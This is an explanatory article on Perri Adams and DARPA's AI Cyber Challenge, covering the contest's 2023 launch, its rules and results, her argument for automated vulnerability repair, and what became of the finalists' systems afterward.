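# Perri Adams and the 2023 launch of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

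## Perri Adams, DARPA and the announcement of August 2023

On 9 August 2023, Perri Adams announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, after the conference's founder, Jeff Moss, opened the meeting. Adams was a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Defense Department. AIxCC was a two-year prize competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA had the backing of the White House, four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that served as adviser.

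Moss told the audience he was about to do something he had never done before, and Infosecurity Magazine (2023) called the announcement a surprise. Adams posted online the same day that the best teams would share nearly $20 million. She was due to moderate a panel on the reasons for the contest two days later at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas each August. In its release, DARPA (2023) placed the launch at Black Hat, but Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* placed it at DEF CON, perhaps because DEF CON was also to host the semifinal in 2024 and the final in 2025.

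### What the competitors had to build

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want. Suppose a water utility runs a program that collects readings from pressure sensors, and each message begins with the length of the reading. The programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for a reading, since no real sensor sends more, but wrote the program to copy however many bytes the message specifies. An attacker who can reach the program over the network sends a message with the length set to 400 bytes. The program copies all 400, and the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. With some care, the attacker can choose what those bytes contain and may be able to run commands on the utility's computer.

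A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Here, one line that discards any message with a stated length of more than 16 would be enough. Even this line is easy to get wrong. A limit of 15 would also stop the attack, but the program would then silently discard every full-length reading. So anyone judging a patch has to check both that the attack fails and that the program still works correctly.

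For decades, programmers have had automatic tools to help them find flaws. These tools use program analysis, which means examining code by reasoning about it or by running it on many inputs. A tool that reasons about the utility's program would follow the length figure from the incoming message to the copying step and report that nothing checks it on the way, but such tools also tend to report many flaws that don't exist. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs, would eventually send an oversized length and crash the program. The crash is hard evidence of a flaw, but a fuzzer reveals nothing about code that its inputs never reach. The newer tool in 2023 was the large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code. It can read and write both, so it can at least propose a patch.

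A cyber reasoning system searches a body of code for vulnerabilities and writes patches for them without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second in the final, reported that teams earned points for finding a vulnerability, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, and that the scoring also rewarded speed and accuracy. The rules forbade any human interaction, so teams could improve their systems only until the deadline. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, recalled in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, that the team discovered a serious fault in its system six hours before the deadline. Kim had feared that a single bad line of code might ruin the entry.

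### DARPA's earlier contests

DARPA mainly funds research done by others, and its program managers decide what to fund. A program manager proposes, designs and runs a program, usually serving a limited term. DARPA's official biography *Adam Bryant*, for example, describes a program manager who held the post from 2019 to 2023 and "conceived, initiated, and led research programs" on radar.

Most such programs run on contracts, so the agency has to pick its researchers before it knows who will succeed. In a prize contest, DARPA publishes a task and a way of scoring it, then pays the teams that score best. Its best-known example is the Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and a Stanford team won the second a year later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told reporters on the day of the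 launch that the agency had modelled AIxCC on the Grand Challenge. He hoped "to again create this kind of new ecosystem", this time of people who secure software.

A closer ancestor of AIxCC was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA launched in 2014 for machines that could find, prove and repair software flaws in real time. It already used the term "cyber reasoning system". More than 100 teams registered, and 28 reached the qualifying round in June 2015, where they had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Together they found vulnerabilities in 99 of them. The top seven teams each received $750,000 to prepare for the final, an eleven-hour match in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 in which the machines attacked one another's software and defended their own, with no people involved. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, then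 finished last against human teams in DEF CON's own hacking contest.

That competition proved that a machine could do every step of the work, but on software that DARPA's contractors had written for it. The programs could be intricate (one simulated particle physics, another played chess), but they all ran on a stripped-down platform with few ways to exchange data with the outside world. This made them much easier to model and test safely than ordinary software. The machines also worked on binaries, the form in which a computer runs a finished program, rather than the source code that programmers write and maintain.

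AIxCC's organisers copied real open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use and change, and inserted new flaws into the copies. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest in its later stages, said on the DARPA podcast that the systems therefore faced millions of lines of real code containing flaws that no person or language model had seen before. This matters because a model's training data may include a published flaw and its fix, and the model could then repeat the answer without finding anything. Inserting the flaws also gave the organisers a known list to score against.

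AIxCC also dropped the duel between machines, so a team gained nothing by breaking into a rival's software. In the semifinal, every team received the same set of "Challenge Projects" (DARPA, 2024), and an algorithm scored each system on the flaws it found and fixed. Because most of the code was real, a system could also find unknown flaws in software that people were using, which was not possible in a contest on purpose-built programs. Tyler Nighswander belonged to the team that won in 2016 and then to Theori, which took third place in AIxCC. Nighswander told the podcast that the team had been fairly confident about the planted problems but was surprised to find real security bugs that the software's own developers did not know about.

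### Adams's career

Adams studied computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, where she belonged to the student security club, RPISEC. She then worked for Boeing and for Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor, on projects for the Defense Department and other government customers. DARPA's *Ms. Perri Adams*, a speaker's biography from 2022, lists the agency among those customers. She next became a technical adviser at DARPA, where she advised on research programs and worked on getting new technology to other parts of government. In June 2022, fourteen months before the announcement at Black Hat, she became a program manager in the agency's Information Innovation Office.

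Alongside these jobs she spent years playing capture-the-flag, a form of competitive hacking. The organisers write programs with deliberate flaws, and teams break into them to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In some versions each team must also patch its own copy before the others exploit it. Adams later helped organise the most prestigious of these contests, held at DEF CON. She discussed both her love of these games and the aims of AIxCC in a Security Conversations interview eleven days after the launch, *DARPA's Perri Adams on CTF hacking, new $20M AI Cyber Challenge* (2023).

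Her experience organising capture-the-flag contests is probably more relevant to AIxCC than her experience playing in them. Organisers have to invent flaws that resemble real ones, separate strong teams from weak ones and can be solved in the time allowed. They also have to design scoring without loopholes, because players will look for them. A competition built on seeded vulnerabilities poses the same problems. Her research interests, as DARPA listed them in 2022, were also relevant, and included finding and repairing vulnerabilities, program analysis and automation. Capture-the-flag could not teach her to work at scale, however. Its programs are usually small enough for a few people to understand over a weekend, and nobody outside the contest depends on them.

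Adams stopped managing AIxCC before it ended. She was still program manager on 20 October 2023, when she appeared in that role in DARPA's *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), a podcast episode released before registration opened for teams competing without DARPA funding. By 17 July 2024 DARPA was calling Carney the program manager and Adams a special assistant to the agency's director, a post in which she advised people across government on AI and cybersecurity. DARPA still scheduled her to present the first semifinal results with Carney at DEF CON that August.

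Carney's background was much like Adams's. His official DARPA biography, *Andrew Carney*, lists earlier work as a technical adviser and contractor at the agency, work on program analysis and automated program repair, and years of playing in and organising capture-the-flag contests. He had returned to government in July 2023, leaving the bank HSBC for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a funder within the US health department. ARPA-H had no part in the launch of AIxCC but joined the competition in March 2024. Carney held posts at both agencies while he ran it, and he announced the winners in August 2025.

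Adams had left DARPA by then or soon after. BSides Canberra's *AI Cats and Mice* (2025) introduced her as a fellow at Dartmouth College's Institute for Security Technology Studies when she gave a keynote on AI and software vulnerabilities in Australia on 26 September 2025. She has also taught as an adjunct professor at SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, according to her speaker's biography for the NDSS Symposium, a security research conference.

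### The White House's part

Reporters heard of the contest before the Black Hat audience did. On Tuesday 8 August, Adams joined a White House press briefing with Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity. Neuberger said the government looked forward to applying the winners' work across federal agencies, and mentioned bugs in the energy grid and in transport signalling, according to FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge to identify and fix open-source software*.

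The next day, the White House and DARPA issued separate releases announcing AIxCC. The White House said that the Biden-Harris administration was launching the competition and that DARPA would lead it. DARPA's release did not mention the White House. FedScoop covered the launch as a White House announcement, while Breaking Defense's *DARPA, White House launch $20M AI, cybersecurity challenge* (2023) reported that the two were teaming up.

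The administration presented the contest as part of a wider policy on AI. In July 2023 it had secured voluntary, non-binding commitments from seven leading AI companies, including all four that supported AIxCC, to manage the risks of their technology. The White House release placed AIxCC alongside these commitments, an executive order then in preparation, and a public test of language models at DEF CON that same week. Infosecurity Magazine saw the challenge as a way for AI companies to prove they were serious about their pledges to use AI for the greater good. The timing makes that reading reasonable, though helping with a contest is much easier than limiting the risks of one's own products.

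Accounts of where the idea came from differ in emphasis. DARPA's later biography, *Perri Adams*, states that she "created" the AI Cyber Challenge. Prabhakar gave the White House a larger role. At the Tuesday briefing, according to Engadget's *The White House's 'AI Cyber Challenge' aims to crowdsource national security solutions*, she praised what the public and private sectors can do together and added, "That's why the White House asked DARPA to take on" the topic of AI for cybersecurity. Fox News also quoted her praise, which supports Engadget's account of the occasion, but the sentence about the request comes from Engadget.

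The two statements are compatible. The request Prabhakar described was broad enough that DARPA could have answered it with a contest, a set of research contracts or something else. Turning a topic into a program with rules and a schedule is a program manager's work, and "created" is a natural word for it. It is harder to tell whether the idea of a contest came before the request. DARPA listed automation and the repair of flaws among Adams's interests in 2022, but not AI, so she may have had such a contest in mind before the White House asked, or she may have designed one in response. Prabhakar already knew the format well because she was DARPA's director from 2012 to 2017, when the agency launched and ran the Cyber Grand Challenge.

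## Adams's argument for the challenge, premise by premise

Adams made her case for AIxCC piece by piece in the Black Hat speech, at press briefings and in a webinar the following month. The argument below combines those pieces.

1. Defenders cannot secure critical code by hand at the scale at which attackers go after it.
2. Recent AI can help to find and fix flaws automatically.
3. The promise of AI is not enough. Something has to bring AI experts and security experts together to fulfil it.
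4. The tools they build can keep defence ahead of offence.

Adams concluded that DARPA should hold a public contest for such tools. She also hoped a successful contest would "show how AI can be used to better society", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

### Premise 1: the scale of the problem

Adams said that the defenders of critical infrastructure "can't do it at the scale it's being attacked". One could object that defenders already had automated tools. Many open-source projects, for example, had their code fuzzed through OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AIxCC final by members of three finalist teams and the organisers, reports that standard fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had seeded in the final's code, after three runs of up to six hours per entry point. If existing tools can catch about half the flaws, part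 of the problem in 2023 may have been that too few people had time to set them up and deal with the output, which new tools alone would not fix.

Firefox is good evidence for Adams's argument. Its developer, Mozilla, has paid security staff, its own fuzzing systems and outside researchers who send in reports. Through 2025 it fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, after it began searching the code with AI models, it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its recent fixes include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. If a team that well equipped had missed so much, a project run by a few volunteers has probably missed more. Attackers also have the easier job, as Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* points out, because they need only one flaw to get in, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

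### Premise 2: what AI could do

On stage in August, Adams spoke of AI's "remarkable potential to secure our code", according to Dark Reading's *DARPA Launches 2-Year Contest to Build AI Tools to Fix Vulnerabilities* (2023). She was more guarded in a webinar on 14 September 2023, saying that language models had found vulnerabilities in some cases but "do have limitations" and needed significant progress. MeriTalk, which covered the webinar, reported that she saw the challenge as a way to combine the new models with traditional methods. She was not relying on full automation alone, since she was also managing a second DARPA program, INGOTS, which aimed to help people identify the most serious flaws and deliberately kept a human in the process.

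The final of August 2025 is the best test of this premise. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Some challenges asked for a search of a whole body of code, and others for a check of one recent change. A system could submit four things:

- a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave (up to 2 points);
- a patch (up to 6 points);
- a verdict on whether another tool's warning was correct (up to 1 point);
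- a bundle linking the submissions that concerned the same flaw (up to 7 points, or as many lost if a link was wrong).

Points for the first three dropped over time, by up to half. DARPA first announced that the teams had found 54 of 70 seeded vulnerabilities. It later determined that there had been only 63 and raised the percentages in an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The original figures still appear in Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

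| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, after DARPA's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded vulnerabilities | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

These totals combine all the teams' results, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 seeded flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The rise since the semifinal is impressive, though not all of it came from better AI. The finalists had another year to work and much larger budgets, and the organisers had dropped a rule that a system could earn points for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself.

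Carney's slides define the most quoted figure, about $152 per task, as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on a warning, so it is not the price of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions at $152 each. That is far more than the number of flaws, so the count probably includes many duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 seeded and 11 real flaws that DARPA counted as patched gives about $6,650 per flaw. That is too high an estimate for one system, because seven teams were repeating one another's work, but neither figure includes salaries.

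The organisers had a list of the seeded flaws, so they could work out what share the systems missed, which nobody can do for real flaws. But that share depends on how hard the organisers make the flaws, and about half of these were fairly easy. Apart from the 34 that fuzzing caught, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, could correctly patch 33 of the 63 when given a proof of the flaw. A few were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in capture-the-flag, and deleting them was the correct patch. The organisers also left five challenges out of the scoring because they lacked a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the code. Much real software has no harness either. So a score of 86% does not mean that these systems would find 86% of the flaws in a hospital's software.

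Still, language models helped. The finalists found 22 seeded flaws that the researchers' fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java code, where fuzzing does badly. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the models, which can read the code, work out what format an input must have and write one that fits. But in 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a specific recent change to examine, which is much easier than searching millions of lines.

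The real flaws are stronger evidence because nobody had planted them. DARPA counted 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, although the software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. All 11 patches were for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

Patching is the weaker half of the result, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Two experts read the 53 Claude Code patches from the study that had passed the automatic checks, and rejected 20 of them. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that no test covered. One, in an image library, produced the wrong colours along edges. The more accurate systems in the contest had an error rate of 16 to 21%, according to the study. That is much better, but a maintainer would still have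 to read every patch.

### How the finalists combined old and new methods

All seven finalists combined program analysis with language models, as Adams had said they would have to. Kim recalled in OpenSSF's *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026) that Team Atlanta had tested every language model service at the start and judged them all unusable. The team entered the semifinal relying on traditional tools. One of its tests replaced the names in code with meaningless words, and the early models failed it. Around the time of the semifinal, newer models began to pass, even on code that the team had written for the test and that could not have been in any model's training data. The team then redesigned its system, Atlantis, around these models.

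Atlantis kept its fuzzers, but language models now supplied them with useful vocabulary and input formats. Atlantis also used symbolic execution, which treats a program's steps as equations and solves them to find which inputs reach a given line. This method gets stuck on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Kim's example was the web server nginx, which compares hashes of text instead of the text itself. A language model can identify the hash function and, for the analysis, replace it with one that leaves the data unchanged, so symbolic execution can continue.

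To repair flaws, Atlantis ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when one produced a valid patch. Team Atlanta wrote that combining many methods this way works only with an independent check on the results. A crash confirms the flaw, and rerunning the same input after the repair tests the patch. Kim told OpenSSF that pointing to suspicious code is the easy part, and that building an input to prove the flaw took the team much longer.

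Trail of Bits gave language models a narrower job in its system, Buttercup. According to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the company's rule was to divide the problem and "use the best technique to solve each sub-problem". Fuzzers did the searching, and language models wrote short programs that produced good starting inputs for them, especially in complicated formats. Four agents then handled the patch in sequence, from diagnosing the cause to learning from failed attempts. The company avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it thought mid-range ones were good enough if the work was divided well.

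Other teams relied more on the models. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews and written before the results came out, estimated that the team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain produced about 90% of its proofs by direct AI reasoning. The team finished fourth, one place behind Theori, which also took an AI-first approach.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between scores to whether a system kept running, so the ranking doesn't show which designs were best. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then stopped gaining ground, probably because one challenge, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits without the penalty for its wrong submissions. According to the study, a system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, could have finished in the top three.

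### Premise 3: whether AI needed a contest

Dark Reading reported that Adams called for a "forcing function" to bring together leading people in AI and security. SC Media's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2023) reports that she asked for a "force multiplier". A forcing function makes people do something they would otherwise put off, while a force multiplier makes an existing effort more effective. "Forcing function" fits her argument better, since she had just said that AI's promise would not be enough, but both outlets agree on the contest's purpose.

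Commercial models might have become good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities without the contest. Michael Sellitto, then interim head of policy at Anthropic, one of the contest's backers, came close to saying so on the day of the launch. He told Dark Reading that "we're not that far away" from AI that can do this well, and that the contest could speed this up.

Events in 2026 support the objection. Early in the year Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, a general commercial model from Anthropic, and fixed 22 security bugs as a result. It then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and in April released fixes for 271 more, of which it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. By the highest count, the seven AIxCC systems together had found 25 real flaws. The comparison is loose, because the AIxCC systems had six days and the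 models of mid-2025, while Mozilla's engineers had months and a product they knew well. But it's hard to see how AIxCC could account for much of the difference. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 and given up on using them widely because they raised too many false alarms. It credits the change to better models and to software that lets a model check a suspected bug by writing and running a test. Mozilla built that software on its existing fuzzing systems after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs, and its account does not mention AIxCC.

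The contest also did not produce the language models its competitors used. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the improvement that changed Kim's mind came from outside the competition.

The contest changed what security researchers worked on. Kim's team of sceptics spent two years on it and put off publishing papers, and he told OpenSSF that public head-to-head scoring drove much of the effort. Every security project in his group at Georgia Tech now uses language models, he said, and Samsung began applying the winning system to its own software straight after the final. Kim is not a neutral source, and better models would probably have persuaded his team eventually. But without the contest, his team would have had less reason to test them again in 2024.

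AIxCC was also arguably early. Mozilla wrote in April 2026 that computers had been "completely incapable" of finding bugs by reasoning through source code a few months before. The AIxCC final, held eight months earlier, at least partly contradicts this. The companies seem to have supplied the ability, while the contest got security experts to use it sooner than they otherwise would have and measured the results in public. This is roughly what Sellitto predicted, but it falls short of Adams's premise if that premise means the tools would not have appeared without a contest.

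### Premise 4: defence and offence

Adams told the Black Hat audience that there was "no silver bullet" in the race between offence and defence, but that new technology could "keep defense one step ahead". But a system that can find a flaw and prove it has also done part of an attacker's work. At the White House briefing the day before, an official who spoke anonymously conceded that criminals and spies also wanted AI to help them find vulnerabilities faster. The official told reporters that the contest was meant to "catalyze a larger community of defenders", according to Roll Call. The scoring also partly addressed the risk, because a patch earned about three times as much as proof of a flaw.

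Mozilla gives the best reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers. A program has a finite number of flaws, and each one its owner fixes is gone for good. When only rare human experts could find the deepest flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for a single one and be fairly sure that the defender had missed it. Cheap machine searching takes away that advantage, and Mozilla even wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It also reported that an elite human researcher could have found any of the new bugs, which suggests that the supply of bugs will run down.

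That argument depends on fixing flaws as fast as machines find them. Mozilla did so for the 271 flaws, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Other projects have fallen behind. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets companies use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and that progress had become limited by how fast they could be verified, disclosed and patched. Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted in a post on the security mailing list site Openwall (2026), showed known patches for 97 (6%) of the 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source projects.

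Some of this lag is because the project was only weeks old. The security company VulnCheck later cited a dashboard figure of 421 patched, but noted that Anthropic's own list showed only 202 fixes and that maintainers had heard about less than a tenth of the findings. The security writer Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he called the shortage of patches "weird", criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate how many of its findings are patched.

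AIxCC had shown a milder form of the same gap. The systems patched 80% of the seeded flaws they found, but only 11 of the 18 real ones by DARPA's count, or 12 of 25 by the later count. Adams and her colleagues were right to make patching worth more than finding, but their contest did not remove the need for someone to check and accept each patch.

Adams's later statements were more cautious than her launch speech. In *AI and White Hat Hacking*, the abstract of her keynote at the security workshop WOOT in August 2024, a year into the contest, Adams (2024) asked whether AI would be a cure-all or would bring only "incremental, but not unsubstantial, gains", and wrote that it was "too soon to offer answers". In *Automating Your Job?*, the abstract of her 2025 keynote at the OffensiveCon conference, she wrote that it would take years to understand fully what AI would do for finding and exploiting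 flaws. She also pointed to limits that no model can remove. One is the halting problem, which means that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. A related result rules out a tool that finds every flaw in every program without false alarms. Another limit is state explosion, in which the number of situations a program can be in grows until nobody can check them all. In the abstract of her September 2025 keynote at BSides Canberra, she described the race as an "accelerating game of cat and mouse" in which AI was changing how flaws get into software as well as how people discover them.

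She still seems to believe that defenders can gain the advantage. The notes for her 26 May 2026 interview on Security Conversations, *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era*, list a segment called "Why this is bigger for defense than for offense". According to the notes, the interview also covered proof engines, which check mathematical proofs that a program does what it should, and the case for building security checks into the AI tools that write code. Both would help defenders more than attackers because they can keep flaws from reaching users.

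The last segment in the notes discusses the idea that "every LLM bug is a public bug". The reasoning is presumably that if one person's model can find a flaw, someone else's can too. VulnCheck has already seen several researchers report the same AI-discovered vulnerability. An attacker with a similar model could also find it in the weeks or months before a maintainer patches it.

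## Why open-source code, and what OpenSSF and ARPA-H did

Adams wanted to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, but AIxCC tested its competitors on open-source projects, most of which are not specific to any industry. At the launch, DARPA explained that most software, and therefore most of the code that needs protection, is open source, and that volunteers often write it. DARPA also cited the Linux Foundation's claim that open-source software is part of "roughly 80% of modern software stacks", including those in phones, cars, electrical grids and factories. A stack is all the software an application needs to run, from the operating system upwards.

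### Where the 80% comes from

DARPA's footnote leads to *Addressing Cybersecurity Challenges in Open Source Software*, a 2022 report that the security company Snyk produced with OpenSSF. In its introduction, Brian Behlendorf, then OpenSSF's general manager, puts the open-source share of a typical modern application stack at 70% to 90% and attributes this to "one report". DARPA's figure of 80% does not appear in the Snyk report and is presumably the middle of his range. Behlendorf had used almost the same sentence in May 2022, in testimony that OpenSSF (2022) submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The testimony links to a 2020 study by the software company Sonatype, which is probably the "one report" he meant.

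DARPA also changed what the number measures. Behlendorf's figure is the share of a program's code that is open source. If a billing program has 100,000 lines of code, and its developers wrote 20,000 and took the rest from open-source libraries, that share is 80%. DARPA's wording refers to the share of programs that contain any open-source code at all, which is higher. BetaNews' *New study highlights the ongoing importance of open source* (2024) put it at up to 96% of codebases.

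The mistake does little harm to DARPA's case, since both correct figures support it. A bigger weakness is that such figures come mostly from ordinary business software. *A Summary of Census II* (Perlow, 2022) explains that the Linux Foundation's own survey of open-source use relied on scans of commercial and enterprise applications, which are weak evidence about the software in electrical grids. And even if most of a grid operator's code is open source, most of its risk may come from other code, because a few thousand lines that open and close circuit breakers can matter more than a million lines of library code.

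A better argument for open source is that one repair helps many users. DARPA's Rob McHenry made this argument on the launch press call, where he said he expected that "a rising tide lifts all boats", FedScoop reported. Snyk found one library, the Spring Framework, in 9% of the Java projects it scanned. Such code can also have very few maintainers. In one dataset Perlow describes, 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines added to the 50 most used packages.

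Open-source code was also much easier to build a contest around. The organisers could copy a project, put flaws in it and give it to every team without asking a company to reveal its secrets. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already packaged more than 1,000 open-source projects for fuzzing, with a standard way to build and test them, and the final used that format. Outsiders could also make sense of the results, which they could not have done with a utility's private code. After the 2024 semifinal, Wheeler (2024) wrote on a public security mailing list that the systems had fixed many of the planted flaws in the web server nginx but had struggled with the Linux kernel. This did not surprise him, because the kernel is huge compared with most projects.

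### A hospital's library and a power plant's controls

The argument works well for a hospital system built on a common open-source library. The final included dcm4che, a Java toolkit for storing and exchanging medical images. If an AIxCC system finds a flaw in it, the project's maintainers first have to check the patch, accept it and publish a new version. The company that sells the hospital its imaging system then has to notice the new version, add it to its product and test the result. Finally, the hospital has to install the update, perhaps while doctors are waiting for scans.

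A patch can get stuck at any of these points. Sometimes the company doesn't know it uses the library, because another library brought it in. Perlow reports that version 1 of log4j, a Java library for keeping logs, was ten times as common in the scanned applications as version 2, although its developers had stopped supporting it in 2015. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in version 2, made news around the world when it became public in December 2021. By the time of Snyk's report the following year, users had fixed it in only about a quarter of containers, the packages in which many applications run.

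Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of health and human services, said health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. He blamed old, specialised devices and the need to keep hospitals running around the clock. The finalists' systems took an average of 45 minutes per patch, so cutting that to one minute would barely have shortened the delay for hospitals.

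The contest's systems needed source code, so they could not be used directly on a power plant's closed control software, whose source code the manufacturer keeps private. The Cyber Grand Challenge was closer to this problem because its machines worked on compiled programs.

But closed products often have open-source parts, and the organisers chose some that are common in small industrial devices. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final included FreeRTOS, an operating system for such devices, and lwIP, which connects them to networks. Neither counted towards the score, because neither had a harness. Mongoose, another networking library for embedded devices, did count, and the systems found both real and planted flaws in it. A manufacturer would have to run one of the systems itself on code that only it can see, so it was important for the teams to publish their systems in a form that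 others could use.

### OpenSSF as "challenge advisor"

All three launch announcements called OpenSSF a "challenge advisor", but they described the job differently. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) and DARPA's release said OpenSSF would guide the teams. The White House added that OpenSSF would help put the winning code to use "right away" to protect America's most vital software. Seven months later, DARPA (2024) said OpenSSF would help develop realistic challenges and make sure that the results could be put to real-world use.

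Omkhar Arasaratnam, then general manager of OpenSSF, called open-source software "an essential and core part of our nation's critical infrastructure" in the 2023 release. He offered DARPA his organisation's experience in securing it. OpenSSF was a sensible choice because it already worked with the projects whose maintainers would have to deal with any flaws the systems found.

OpenSSF probably spent more time advising the organisers than the teams. Its chief security architect, Christopher Robinson, recalled on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that an "ethical wall" had separated the competitors from the organisers and OpenSSF until the contest ended. The organisers took realism seriously. In the final, each type of task imitated a normal event in a project, such as a new release or a proposed change to the code. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based the points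 on how much of a developer's time each answer would save or waste. It is hard to tell how much of this came from OpenSSF.

### What happened to the winning code

The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Four released theirs on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three did so later. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered another $1.4 million to teams that could get their technology into real infrastructure software.

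More than half a year after the code's release, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems and judged them "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The systems were designed for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Every team had also built its system as a single piece, so nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent without rewriting one of them. Running a system without spending limits could cost more than $1,000 an hour, which was a further obstacle for volunteers.

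"Largely unusable" is a little harsh. By the same study's count, three teams had released versions that could run on a single machine, and a fourth had published instructions for doing so. Most of the researchers were at Georgia Tech, where much of Team Atlanta was based, and they were introducing their own solution. But the winning system was one that others could not easily run, and the White House had promised to put the winning code to use right away.

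Their framework, OSS-CRS, runs these systems on an ordinary machine, limits their spending on language models and lets them exchange results. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format. After moving Atlantis to it, the researchers found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity.

In 2026 OpenSSF took over as host of OSS-CRS and of FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth. It also runs a group where the former competitors and anyone else interested can work together. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports what some of the teams have found since the contest:

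| Team | Flaws found | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed with fixes under way |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 in other software | not given |

The projects include the programming language PHP and the printing system CUPS, both widely used, so the finds are useful. Maintainers had fixed 58% of FuzzingBrain's flaws, compared with 6% in Anthropic's early figures for Project Glasswing, although 62 reports are much easier to handle than 1,596. But in each case the people who built the system also ran it. There is much less evidence of maintainers using the systems on their own code, which they would need to do for the tools to spread beyond a few expert teams. Carney told the OpenSSF podcast in February 2026 that he had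 not yet seen the potential of automated patching "realized the way that it really could be".

### The burden on maintainers

Many maintainers had grown wary of AI by then. Chin and colleagues describe how curl, a tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty programme after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, complained that Google had sent them reports of valid bugs without patches. They called the reports "CVE slop", after the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

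AIxCC's organisers tried to avoid both problems. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which hired the security company Ada Logics to check the real flaws from the final before anyone reported them. Woeste, who works for OSTIF, writes that the engineers reproduced all 27 candidates, though Zhang and colleagues counted 25. In several cases the engineers sent the maintainers a patch along with the bug report.

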